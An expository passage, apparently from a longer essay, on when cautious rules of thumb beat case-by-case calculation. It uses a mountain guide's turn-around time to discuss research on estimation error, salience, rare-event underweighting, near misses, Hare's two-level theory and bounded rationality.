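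They also calculated how much more careful each person should be. In their model, true values and errors each follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act whenever their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, the threshold rises to 1. These thresholds assume that everyone knows how many others there are and that they all follow the same policy.

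Here, at last, is an argument that recommends holding back and not merely using a simpler method. It has a mirror image, however. When any member of a group can block a step, the decision rests with the most pessimistic person, and the group acts too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the veto in the United Nations Security Council. On a mountain, it might be a party of five in which anyone can insist on going down. If each of them has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a good day, the party wrongly turns back on 41% of good days. By the same reasoning, each of them should be slower to object. (They may still prefer the veto, of course, if missing a summit is much less bad than a fall.)

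Both versions assume that people's errors are independent. If all five people rely on the same faulty forecast, they will be right or wrong together, and the figure falls from 41% toward 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less likely to act, or to block, on their own judgment alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, as they concede, the historical record doesn't support the principle. Their model is compatible with that record, because letting anyone act does little harm to good ideas when only one person has to see their merit. If each of five people has an even chance of wrongly rejecting a good idea, it still goes ahead 97% of the time, compared with half the time if a majority had to approve it. Whether people should conform therefore depends on how many of the disputed ideas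 are bad and how bad they are, which the model doesn't specify.

### Equal shares

Investment is a good field for studying the harm from error on its own, because data are plentiful and the calculations are easy. In the standard method, introduced by Harry Markowitz in 1952, an investor estimates each asset's average return, how much that return fluctuates, and how the assets move together, then calculates the mix with the best balance between return and fluctuation. This takes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simplest alternative, putting an equal share of the money into each asset, requires no estimates.

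*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing models with dividing money equally among the available assets, using seven sets of historical returns. Each model used past data to set its portfolio, which was then tested on later months. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal shares on the Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe investment, divided by the size of the fluctuations), the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, or the amount of trading required.

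Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example of how the calculation goes wrong. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, fluctuate equally and move almost exactly together, so the right choice is to put half the money in each. But if the investor overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, at 9%, the calculated portfolio has 635% of the money in that asset, financed by a 535% bet against the other. An equal split avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the estimate.

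DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with figures typical of the American stock market, the basic version of Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months of data for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal shares. Investors usually use 60 or 120 months.

Popular retellings of this result claim that the mathematics will start to pay off in about five hundred years. Collins quotes one such version in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* and warns that the story gets messier in the academic research. The five-hundred-year figure is for the basic method with 50 assets. Finding that no model is consistently better than equal shares is also a weaker result than finding that equal shares are best. In the draft, a model that limits fluctuations and forbids betting against assets had the best Sharpe ratio overall, though its lead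 over equal shares was not statistically significant on any of the seven datasets. DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they used equal shares as a benchmark and did not mean to recommend the rule.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the fault lay in the inputs. A short stretch of recent data gives poor estimates of expected returns, and they argued that optimization does better than equal shares if the investor bases those estimates on a much longer history or even on simple, plausible assumptions. This fits the draft's finding that errors in expected returns did much more damage than errors in how the assets move together. Bazerman and Greene proposed much the same remedy for biased inputs, and it looks practical here at least.

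The choice of test may also have helped the simple rule. Most of the "assets" were ready-made portfolios of many shares. Hedge Fund Alpha notes a comment by DeMiguel and colleagues that this gives an even split an advantage, because splitting money equally loses less when the holdings are already diversified. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues for a compromise in which the investor uses a little information, such as how much each asset fluctuates, and ignores the rest.

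So the study gives good evidence that a rule that ignores nearly everything can match a calculation that uses poor estimates. It doesn't support caution, because an investor who follows the rule puts all their money into the assets on the list, however risky they are.

### Ignoring the long run

The case is harder when people have good reason to think that what they ignore matters most. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that most of the expected value of nearly any option lies in its effects on the very distant future. Getting up early might make someone more productive, which might influence a student who later holds power, and so on for centuries. Nobody can work out these effects. It seems to follow that people cannot know even whether to get up early, and that trying to find out would take years longer than they have to decide.

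Thorstad and Mogensen reject several ways around the problem. Gathering more evidence adds to the work, and the long-run effects of gathering it are just as hard to know. People can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, because they usually have some evidence about them, such as that early risers get more done. Assigning exact probabilities makes the choice depend on differences that nobody can judge. For example, a person should presumably sleep in if getting up early had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a future catastrophe and sleeping in had a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar one.

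Their own answer resembles Bales's, but concerns what is rational rather than what is right. Frank buys shares in a company because mysterious voices tell him to. On his evidence the shares happen to be the best investment, so he makes the rational choice in an irrational way. In a case they take from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. It would be rational for the man to make himself temporarily mad, because threats would then be useless, but his thinking while mad would not be rational. If a choice and the thinking involved can differ in whether they are rational, people may know how they should decide without knowing which option is best.

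They illustrate this with three decisions. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects. Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organization decide, or do a quick version of the same analysis. Someone deciding whether to get up should look at the next few hours and choose.

They give two justifications for the quicker methods, and these match the difference between cost and error. The first is that extra thought eventually costs more than it improves the decision. The second is that extra information can make a prediction worse even if it is free. Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

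expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a method's tendency to be wrong in the same direction every time. Variance is how much its answers change when it learns from a different set of data. A method's expected squared error includes the square of its bias plus its variance. Suppose a simple method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, which add 4 + 1 = 5 to the error. A more complicated method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 6 adds 1 + 6 = 7. The complicated method does worse, even though it captures more of the truth, because it also picks up accidents in the data. Adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last would have this effect. Equal shares have no variance, because the split is the same whatever the data.

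Predictions about the distant future need many variables and assumptions, and nobody can check them. Thorstad and Mogensen conclude that leaving out long-run effects may often reduce the quality of a decision only slightly, though they do not say that considering less is always better. Their three verdicts are intuitions that they ask the reader to grant. The lack of long-run tests also weakens their case, since nobody can check that simple methods do well over centuries either.

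Their view also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to replace analysis with a cautious habit. They recommend quick rules when little is at stake and detailed analysis when a lot is, and caution matters most when a lot is at stake. The guide can rely on a habit and still follow their advice, because she faces the same dangerous choice many times and can analyse it carefully once. A person deciding whether to emigrate or have a major operation doesn't face a series of similar choices, so for them this argument favours more calculation.

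### From simple rules to cautious ones

"Always go on" is as simple a rule as "always turn back", and it leaves as little room for a client's pleading. Someone who can't trust their calculations has a reason to consider both kinds of rule. To prefer the cautious one, they also need to know how often each rule is right and how bad its mistakes are. If one late day in ten is good, always going on loses the guide an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.72 units per late day, and always turning back is clearly better. If nine in ten are good, always going on gains her an average of 0.52 units, and the cautious rule is worse, even though her arithmetic could be equally unreliable in both cases.

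The direction of her mistakes also matters. Suppose she only ever overestimates the danger, so she sometimes turns back on a good day but never goes on when she shouldn't. Every summit she reaches is then worth reaching, so a rule that always sent her home at 14:00 could only make her worse off, unless the calculating itself tires her too much. Apart from saving her that effort, the rule can help her only if she sometimes underestimates the danger.

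## How does salience distort judgments of risk?

What the guide notices partly determines whether she underestimates or exaggerates danger. Salience is how strongly something draws attention, regardless of its importance, and it can make a calculation wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

Suppose the 3% risk on an ordinary late day consists of a 0.9% chance of a slip on the way down, a 0.9% chance of rockfall and a 1.2% chance of a storm. The sky is clear, the rocks are still, and the guide is thinking only about the icy step below her. She leaves rockfall and the storm out of her sum, gets 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and goes on. She could also list all three dangers but put the chances of rockfall and a storm near zero because the afternoon seems calm, or accept the full 3% and still choose as though it were much smaller.

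Salience can affect which outcomes a person considers, how probable they seem and how much they count in the choice. It can exaggerate danger in the same ways. A guide who watched an avalanche last week may put the risk of another at 2% on a late day with good conditions. If the real risk from all causes is 0.2%, she may take her party down unnecessarily.

### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when examples are easy to recall for some other reason.

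In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, and 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters. In another version, paying participants for correct answers made no difference.

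In a second experiment, participants listened to a list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who then said whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other participants tried to recall the names, and on average they remembered 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

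These errors can't come from fear or from a sensible policy of erring on the safe side, because the letter K poses no danger. The same shortcut can distort estimates of danger in either direction. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the example of an adventurous expedition, whose risk people judge by imagining what might go wrong. The expedition will look extremely dangerous if someone vividly describes many possible disasters, and too safe if the real dangers are hard to imagine.

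### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues made 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Most people chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but some mistakes were very large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

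Another group learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly deaths from the other causes. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme guesses.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
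| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The table combines two errors. People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, which could happen without salience if they were unsure and kept their guesses near the middle. They also gave dramatic causes higher estimates than quiet ones that killed similar numbers of people. These participants put homicide at less than half its true figure, although it is often cited as a danger that people overestimate. They overestimated it only relative to a cause like diabetes, which they underestimated by a factor of 18.

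Whether a precaution meets the threshold p > c/L depends on the danger's probability, not on how that danger ranks against others. People can worry about homicide far more than about diabetes and still take too few precautions against both.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news was partly responsible for people's distorted judgments of risk. On the 184 days they checked, the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from diabetes.

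Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this explanation by reanalysing the original American data together with two later replications, from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage strongly over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets. However, people's estimates were reliably biased towards dramatic causes only in the American data, and the three datasets combined provided evidence against such a bias. Because Pachur compared how the causes ranked, a conservative measure, people may still exaggerate vivid dangers in ways that leave the order unchanged. Even so, the evidence for the popular claim that people fear whatever is in the news is weaker than commonly assumed.

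Further analyses by Pachur suggest that people instead estimate these risks from deaths among the people they know. That protects them from the newspaper's bias, but one person's acquaintances are a small sample, and most rare causes of death will not appear in it.

### Learning the odds from experience

Small samples were also central to experiments that found the opposite of exaggeration. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half read a description of each option, such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The other half saw only two buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's option, and the students could press as often as they liked before choosing one button to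 play for money.

Four of the six problems offered a certain result and a gamble.

| Certain result | Gamble | Rare outcome of the gamble | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
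| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

The precaution in the first row has c = 3 and L = 32, so its threshold is 3/32, or about 9.4%. At a 10% risk, it is just worth taking. Most people who read the odds took it, but most who had sampled did not.

People who learned by sampling outcomes chose as if rare outcomes of every kind mattered less. Experience did not simply make them bolder, since they were less willing to gamble when the rare outcome was a prize or an escape from a loss. A guide who relies on her own experience may therefore give too little weight to both the rare accident and the rare late afternoon when going on would be safe.

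Across the six problems, the share of people who chose the option with the higher expected value differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Each group had only 25 people per problem, so the gap may well be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Much of the distortion came from small samples. The median participant pressed the two buttons 15 times in total, or about seven times each, and an outcome with a 10% probability fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. In the experiment, 78% of the sampling group saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Drawing more often only partly corrects this. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that if 1,000 people each drew 20 times, 392 would see the 10% outcome once or never, 285 would see it twice, and 323 would see it more often. The average across all 1,000 people is correct, but more of them see the outcome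 too rarely than too often.

The guide's case is worse, because a 3% risk comes up less often than a 10% one. If she has continued past 14:00 on 15 ordinary late days, there is a 63% chance that nothing went wrong on any of them. At least one accident becomes more likely than not only after 23 such days. Unlike a student who draws a loss and can press the button again, a guide who has a bad enough accident stops climbing. The guides still around to give advice have therefore disproportionately been lucky.

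Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that they do, according to Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. In 2018 Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They found a robust gap. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when sampling error was close to zero.

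The dispute affects which remedy would help the guide. If her only problem is that she has seen too few late afternoons, a table of accident statistics would solve it. If she also gives too little weight to a risk she has estimated correctly, the table won't be enough, and a habit of turning back might do more good.

Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, point out that most of this research uses a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options based on numbers. On a mountain, people also see the weather and hear stories from colleagues, and conditions differ from one afternoon to the next. The arithmetic of small samples still applies there, but the figures measured in the laboratory may not hold.

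### Safety devices and near misses

A long run of safe experiences can make people less likely to take a precaution. Putting on a seat belt takes a little effort on every trip, while the chance of an accident on any one trip is extremely low, so a driver who leaves the belt off nearly always saves the effort and comes to no harm. Eldad Yechiam, Ido Erev and Greg Barron reported a similar pattern in 2006 among owners of car radios with a front panel that can be removed to make the radio useless to a thief. People bought the radios for this protection, but over time they removed the panel less often when they left the car.

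Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005) proposed in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response* that personal experience helps explain why people respond differently to rare terrorist attacks. Someone who takes the bus to work every day can recall hundreds of uneventful rides, while a foreign tourist deciding whether to visit relies mostly on the news.

A cautious habit can also undermine itself in this way. Most alarms from a well-set smoke detector are false, and most of the guide's decisions to turn back early will also look unnecessary afterward, so the longer she follows the rule, the more evidence she seems to have that she doesn't need it.

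Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to count near misses as successes, even though near misses should help them judge risk by showing what could have happened. Students and NASA personnel rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager who failed. In another experiment, two groups saw the same data on failures, and the group that also read about earlier near misses was more likely to choose the riskier option.

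Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A guide affected in this way accepts that the probability of failure is 3% but acts as though it were lower.

Some change of mind after a lucky escape is reasonable. Suppose one in ten late days is good, with a risk of 0.2%, and the rest carry a risk of 3%. Coming down safely raises the probability that this was a good day from 10% to about 10.3%. A guide who decides after one safe descent that the afternoon was fine all along is concluding far more than the evidence supports. If a rock landed a metre from her on the way down, she should probably raise her estimate of the risk, even though nobody was hurt.

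*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. A guide who wants to keep her habit could therefore record the rock that missed as an accident that almost happened.

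### Everest, May 1996

The best-known real counterpart to the guide's 14:00 rule comes from Mount Everest. On 10 May 1996, two commercial expeditions led by Rob Hall and Scott Fischer set out for the summit from the south side. They were supposed to turn back by 14:00. Several climbers reached the top after that, including one of Hall's clients at about 16:00. A storm caught them on the way down, and five members of the two teams died, including both leaders. Three of Hall's clients had turned back before noon and survived.

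Salience could have contributed, because the summit was close and visible and the storm had not arrived. The last client to reach the top had also turned back just short of it the year before. But the climbers were also short of oxygen, they were delayed on the ropes, and both leaders had a business interest in getting clients to the top. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

The disaster is even weaker evidence about how dangerous it is to break a turn-around time. Estimating that danger would require knowing how many other parties had gone on too late and come down unharmed, but people rarely write books about those parties. Suppose the real risk were only 0.3% per late party, well below the guide's break-even point of 1%. Among 300 late parties, there would still be a 59% chance of at least one disaster. So a single disaster is unsurprising even if most of the late parties were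 right to go on.

Everest is the example that comes to mind first, which is a reason to be careful with it. A climber who adopts a turn-around rule because of the 1996 disaster there may have chosen a good rule, but they chose it through the availability heuristic.

### Which way should a habit lean?

People probably give too little weight to a rare danger if they know it mostly from occasions when nothing happened. A habit should then make them more cautious than they feel. This applies to late descents, seat belts and computer backups. If they know the danger mainly from striking stories or pictures, they may give it too much weight, and a habit should make them calmer than they feel. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that precaution follows vivid fears, which is a reason not to train only habits of caution.

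The evidence for these two corrections is unequal. Many experiments, though artificial ones, have found that people neglect rare events when they learn about them from experience. The experiments with letters and names show that people overestimate what comes easily to mind, but they didn't involve dangers. Pachur's analysis of real causes of death found no reliable exaggeration of dramatic ones outside the American data. A vivid danger can also be a large one, as motor vehicle accidents are, so a person should look for figures before training themselves to worry less about something because it is vivid.

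The guide may need both corrections if she has read about Everest and has come down safely from twenty late summits. Research on safety warnings suggests that some people keep taking a risk after an adequate warning simply because it has turned out well for them before. If so, she would do better to adopt her rule at the start of her career than after a long run of luck.

Salience shapes intuitions too, so she can't count on a good intuition to correct for it. Her unease at 13:50 may come from last week's avalanche, and her calm from those twenty safe descents. Knowing about the problem is not enough to fix it either. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants that memorable and well-publicized causes of death tend to mislead people, and asked them to improve on earlier answers that had been badly wrong. On average, 53.8% of their answers were improvements, compared with 52.4% in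 a group that wasn't told what causes these errors.

A guide's intuition can correct for salience only if she trains it on something other than what she happens to have noticed, such as accident records. If the risk of an accident is 1% on each late day, a guide with 15 late days has an 86% chance of seeing none. If 40 guides each report on 15 late days, there is only about a 0.2% chance that none of them has an accident to report. The combined record still has to include the guides who died, and to separate good days from bad ones.

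A rule to turn back at 14:00 helps a climber on the ridge, because 14:00 comes whatever she is thinking about. But it doesn't help her decide which dangers need a rule. After reading about Everest, she may train herself for years to turn back on time and never think to make a rule about the long drive home when she is exhausted.

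## How can a rule guide a choice that it does not justify?

The guide would be more likely to think of the drive home if she had a method for choosing her rules that didn't depend on which dangers she had noticed. Hare (1978) described one in *Moral Conflicts*. He held that people need slow thinking to select their principles and quick thinking to apply them, and that philosophers go wrong when they treat the two as competing.

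### The archangel and the prole

Hare began with a small dilemma. A man has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford. Then a lifelong friend turns up from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The man thinks he ought to keep his promise and also ought to show his friend round. If he chooses the colleges, he will feel bad about the picnic, even though he is sure he chose correctly.

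The bad feeling belongs to what Hare called intuitive thinking, which relies on simple principles that people learn in advance, such as "keep your promises", and on the feelings attached to them. The principles have to be simple because people can't learn very complicated ones, and because a principle is only useful if it covers many situations that differ in detail. Without such principles, a person would be like a driver who had to work out from scratch, at every moment, how to steer and brake. Hare thought prudential and technical decisions were like moral ones in this respect, so his theory also covers a guide who only wants to get her party home.

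The decision to show the friend round comes from critical thinking, which makes no appeal to moral intuitions. The man considers his situation in as much detail as he needs and looks for a judgment he could accept in every exactly similar situation, including those in which he is one of the children or the friend. Hare argued that only a judgment that does the best overall for everyone involved passes this test, so critical thinking reaches the same verdicts as act-utilitarianism. A guide who thinks critically has to consider a client's fall as if she were the client, as well as from her own position.

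Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He works out each case in an instant, so he needs no principles or good habits. The prole, named after the working class in Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically even when he has time, so he has to get his principles from other people. Everyone resembles each of them to some degree and at different times. The guide is more like the archangel the evening before the climb than he is on the ridge with a client pleading. A trainee who turns back at 14:00 because his employer told him to, without knowing why, is for the moment in the prole's position.

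### Choosing the principles

In critical thinking, people select a principle by looking at what would happen if they trained themselves to follow it. Hare's example is wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, a person who wants to avoid injury should wear one. The 5% might include a crash in which the belt holds an unconscious driver in a burning car when he would otherwise have been thrown clear. Hare complained that novelists and philosophers turn people against sound principles by describing rare exceptions as if they were everyday events.

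The percentages aren't quite enough to decide whether to wear the belt. If the belt did more than 19 times as much harm in the bad cases as it did good in the others, it would be better not to wear it. Hare's general instruction allows for this, since he said to weigh the size of the good and bad effects against how likely each case is.

He described the best principles as those whose acceptance leads to actions closest to the ones people would choose if they could think critically all the time. "Closest" should not be read as the largest number of matching choices. An archangel would know whether an accident was coming, so over a hundred ordinary late days with a 3% risk he would go on about 97 times and turn back about three times. A guide who always goes on would therefore match him on far more days than one who always turns back, even though always going on is much the worse policy.

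Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, compares two decision procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. One produces 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters. The other produces 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best available, yet it may well do more good overall. Hare said that a utilitarian could also judge principles by the utility of accepting them, which is how a rule used as a guide needs to be judged.

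Hare also distinguished the right act from the rational one. The right act is what the archangel would choose. The rational act is the one "most likely to be right", a definition he admitted was crude and inaccurate. Taken literally, it implies that the guide should go on up the mountain on every ordinary late day, because going on turns out well 97% of the time. It makes more sense to call her rational when she follows the principles she has good reason to expect will do best across all the cases.

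### Guilt about a justified exception

Hare disliked the term "rule of thumb" for these principles because gunners and navigators use rules of thumb to save time and thought, and feel no guilt when they break one. He contrasted this with an imagined case in which he smuggles a woman out of East Berlin in his baggage because the police would otherwise use her to get at her father. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies. He is sure that he ought to lie but feels guilty, and he thought he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

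When the guide first works out her rule, it is a rule of thumb like a gunner's. It becomes a principle of Hare's kind once she has trained herself to dislike breaking it. The dislike protects her from what he called "cooking" the critical thinking, as people do when they persuade themselves that a convenient lie will do a lot of good and hardly any harm. It will also make her uneasy on the rare occasion when she is right to break the rule and go on, and Hare would not want her to get rid of that unease.

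### When to think again

Critical thinking is most clearly necessary when two principles conflict. Suppose the guide sees an injured climber lying just above her at 14:00. Under one of her principles she should go down, and under another she should help. Both come from her training, so using that training to choose between them would be circular. Hare added that the question of whether to rely on training can arise in any situation, since each new one differs somehow from those in which a person learned the principle.

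Hare did not say how often people should think critically. "There is no philosophical answer to the question," he wrote, because it depends on each person's powers of thought and character. People have to know themselves well enough to judge when they can trust their own critical thinking. But someone has to think critically at some point to select the principles. A guide who never reviews her rule, even in winter with a season's records in front of her, is not following Hare's recommendation.

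The people who most need this advice will find it hardest to use. An overconfident guide on the ridge will think she can reason like the archangel, but her overconfidence prevents her from doing so.

### Goods that calculation destroys

Hare's case for principles rests on human limitations. In *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986), Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan argued instead that some goods are lost if a person keeps calculating. Someone who wants the best consequences therefore has a reason to restrict how much they calculate. A guest who checks every ten minutes whether a party is still worth staying for will probably enjoy it less, however accurate the checks are.

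This reason can apply even to a perfect calculator. Suppose the guide could assess the slope instantly and without error, and her clients knew that she decided afresh each afternoon. From 13:30 they might argue with her and watch the clock instead of their feet. They would have nothing to argue about if they knew that she never reopened the question. If one late day in ten is good, perfect calculation gains her an average of 0.08 units per late day, so she would do better to stop calculating if the arguments lose her more than that.

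Hooker describes a similar loss in morality. If people expected others to steal or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves that it would do more good, they would have to spend much of their time protecting their property and could hardly cooperate. People can rely on someone known to keep promises in a way that they can't rely on someone known to calculate whether keeping each promise would do more good.

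A person can restrict calculation in this way and still believe that consequences justify the restriction. Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is similar, since he acts from ordinary attachments but would change them if they stopped doing good. The restriction also doesn't have to apply all year. The guide can review the rule at home in January without leading her clients to argue about it on the ridge.

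### Putting a price on deliberation

Hare left it to each person to judge when to think again. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, try to make that judgment more precise. They treat a moral maxim as a principle that is close to right in many situations, and they divide the choice to break one into two decisions. The agent first decides whether to consider an exception and, if she does, then decides whether to make it.

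In their model, following the maxim is worth 0. Breaking it has an even chance of gaining 2N or losing 2N, and the agent can find out which by thinking for a certain time. If she learns that she would gain, she breaks the maxim, and if she learns that she would lose, she follows it. The value of thinking is therefore

½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N.

She should think if N is greater than the value of the time it takes. So the model maximizes the expected value of the choice minus the value of the time spent reaching it. Agrawal and Danks give the example of someone whose friend asks where their weapon is. Normally the person should tell the truth, and it may not be worth deliberating about whether to lie. But it clearly is worth deliberating if the friend has become ill and seems likely to hurt someone.

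In the model, the size of the possible loss doesn't affect the value of thinking for an agent who follows a cautious rule, a consequence that Agrawal and Danks don't draw. If breaking the maxim risked losing 200N instead of 2N, thinking would still be worth N, because an agent who follows the maxim avoids the loss anyway. For a guide who always turns back, with one good late day in ten, thinking is worth at most the same 0.08 units. For a guide who always goes on, thinking could save 2 units on nine days in ten, so it is worth up to 1.8 units, more than 20 times as much. On this model, then, danger alone is a weak reason to reconsider a rule that already keeps people away from it. Thorstad and Mogensen's recommendation of detailed analysis when a lot is at stake therefore counts less against relying on a cautious habit in dangerous places than it seemed to.

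The calculation assumes that thinking always gives the right answer. A guide who unknowingly mistakes one ordinary late day in five for a good one will lose more than she gains by acting on her judgment. If she knew her error rate, she would turn back even on days that looked good, so thinking would have no value because it wouldn't change her decision.

Agrawal and Danks also use the model to explain how people behave. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has to accept the division. People tend to give away a smaller share as the sum grows, perhaps $5 out of $10 but $200 out of $500. The model predicts this, because a larger sum makes it more worthwhile to think about breaking a norm of fairness. But the same pattern would appear if people found it harder to part with $250 than with $5, so it only weakly supports the model. Agrawal and Danks do not claim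 that people are morally right to keep more.

Agrawal and Danks's account of strong aversions is more useful for understanding caution. Someone considering Russian roulette might imagine outcomes one at a time. If death comes to mind as often as it would occur, one time in six, there is a 16% chance that ten imagined outcomes won't include it. Agrawal and Danks adopt a proposal by Falk Lieder and colleagues that people with limited time should imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen. They report that, with this adjustment, imagining a single outcome gives a 99.99% chance of refusing to play. Their formula actually gives 50%. Under the formula, an outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability times its distance from the average, and those products are always equal in a gamble with two outcomes. Reaching 99.99% would take 14 imagined outcomes, compared with 51 without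 the adjustment.

That is still a large saving, which suggests the guide may do well to imagine accidents on far more than 3% of descents, as long as she doesn't conclude that accidents are that common.

The first decision, whether thinking is worthwhile, is the harder problem. To make it, the agent needs some idea of what she would find out by thinking, and getting that idea takes thought. Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate the value of thinking, and they cite experiments in which people adapt sensibly when they must trade speed against accuracy. They have shown that someone who makes the first decision well can follow maxims without the blind obedience that critics call rule worship, and without adding exceptions until the maxims turn into case-by-case calculation. But they leave open what shortcuts people use and how an agent on a ridge at 14:00 could make that decision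 well.

### Two paradoxes

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) treats this difficulty as an instance of a general one, the regress of deciding how to decide, which Bales had encountered in arguments against act-utilitarianism. The regress seems to leave a person with no complete description of the problem they face, and perhaps with no rational option.

The other paradox is that rational deliberation can lead to an irrational act. A traveller who needs a hotel for a conference decides to book the first room she finds that costs under $150, lies within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is sensible, but it makes her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if she saw both rooms side by side. The economist Frank Knight accepted the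 paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth.

Most researchers on bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and computing power should think, avoid this conclusion by judging an act according to the deliberation behind it. Thorstad calls this the way of indirection. If the traveller chose her method rationally, then booking the room it led her to was rational. Some theorists extend the idea to the regress by showing that the endless series of decisions settles on one answer, which then determines what is rational at every earlier stage.

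Thorstad objects that this approach can count obvious mistakes as rational. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. There is evidence that they sense they might be wrong, but it can be reasonable not to check every quick answer, because checking takes effort. So the way they monitor their own thinking may be rational. If the rationality of everything else follows from the rationality of that monitoring, "10 cents" was a rational answer too, which is hard to believe.

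The other common response lowers the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad calls this the way of weakening. It has some appeal when someone is choosing among fancy vinegars at a supermarket, where any decent bottle will do. But it permits someone to sell a house for a satisfactory price when she could get more at no extra cost, delay or risk. And people who learn that they booked the wrong hotel room don't usually defend the choice as good enough. Lowering the standard doesn't stop the regress either, since a person still has to decide what counts as good enough.

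Thorstad's own solution, level separation, applies the same demanding standard separately to acts and to ways of deliberating. Each is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected value. The two verdicts can differ because the effort of deliberating lowers the expected value of a way of deliberating, but not of the act it leads to. The traveller's booking was therefore irrational even though the deliberation behind it was rational. Likewise, the guide's rule can be rational even though turning back on a good afternoon is not.

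On this view, the regress is a set of separate problems, and a person can solve one without first solving those above it. People probably face only the first few, because they can't control their thinking at any higher level. Even there, they often go by a feeling of confidence or difficulty instead of calculating. So the guide's rule can be rational even though she never deliberated about how to choose rules.

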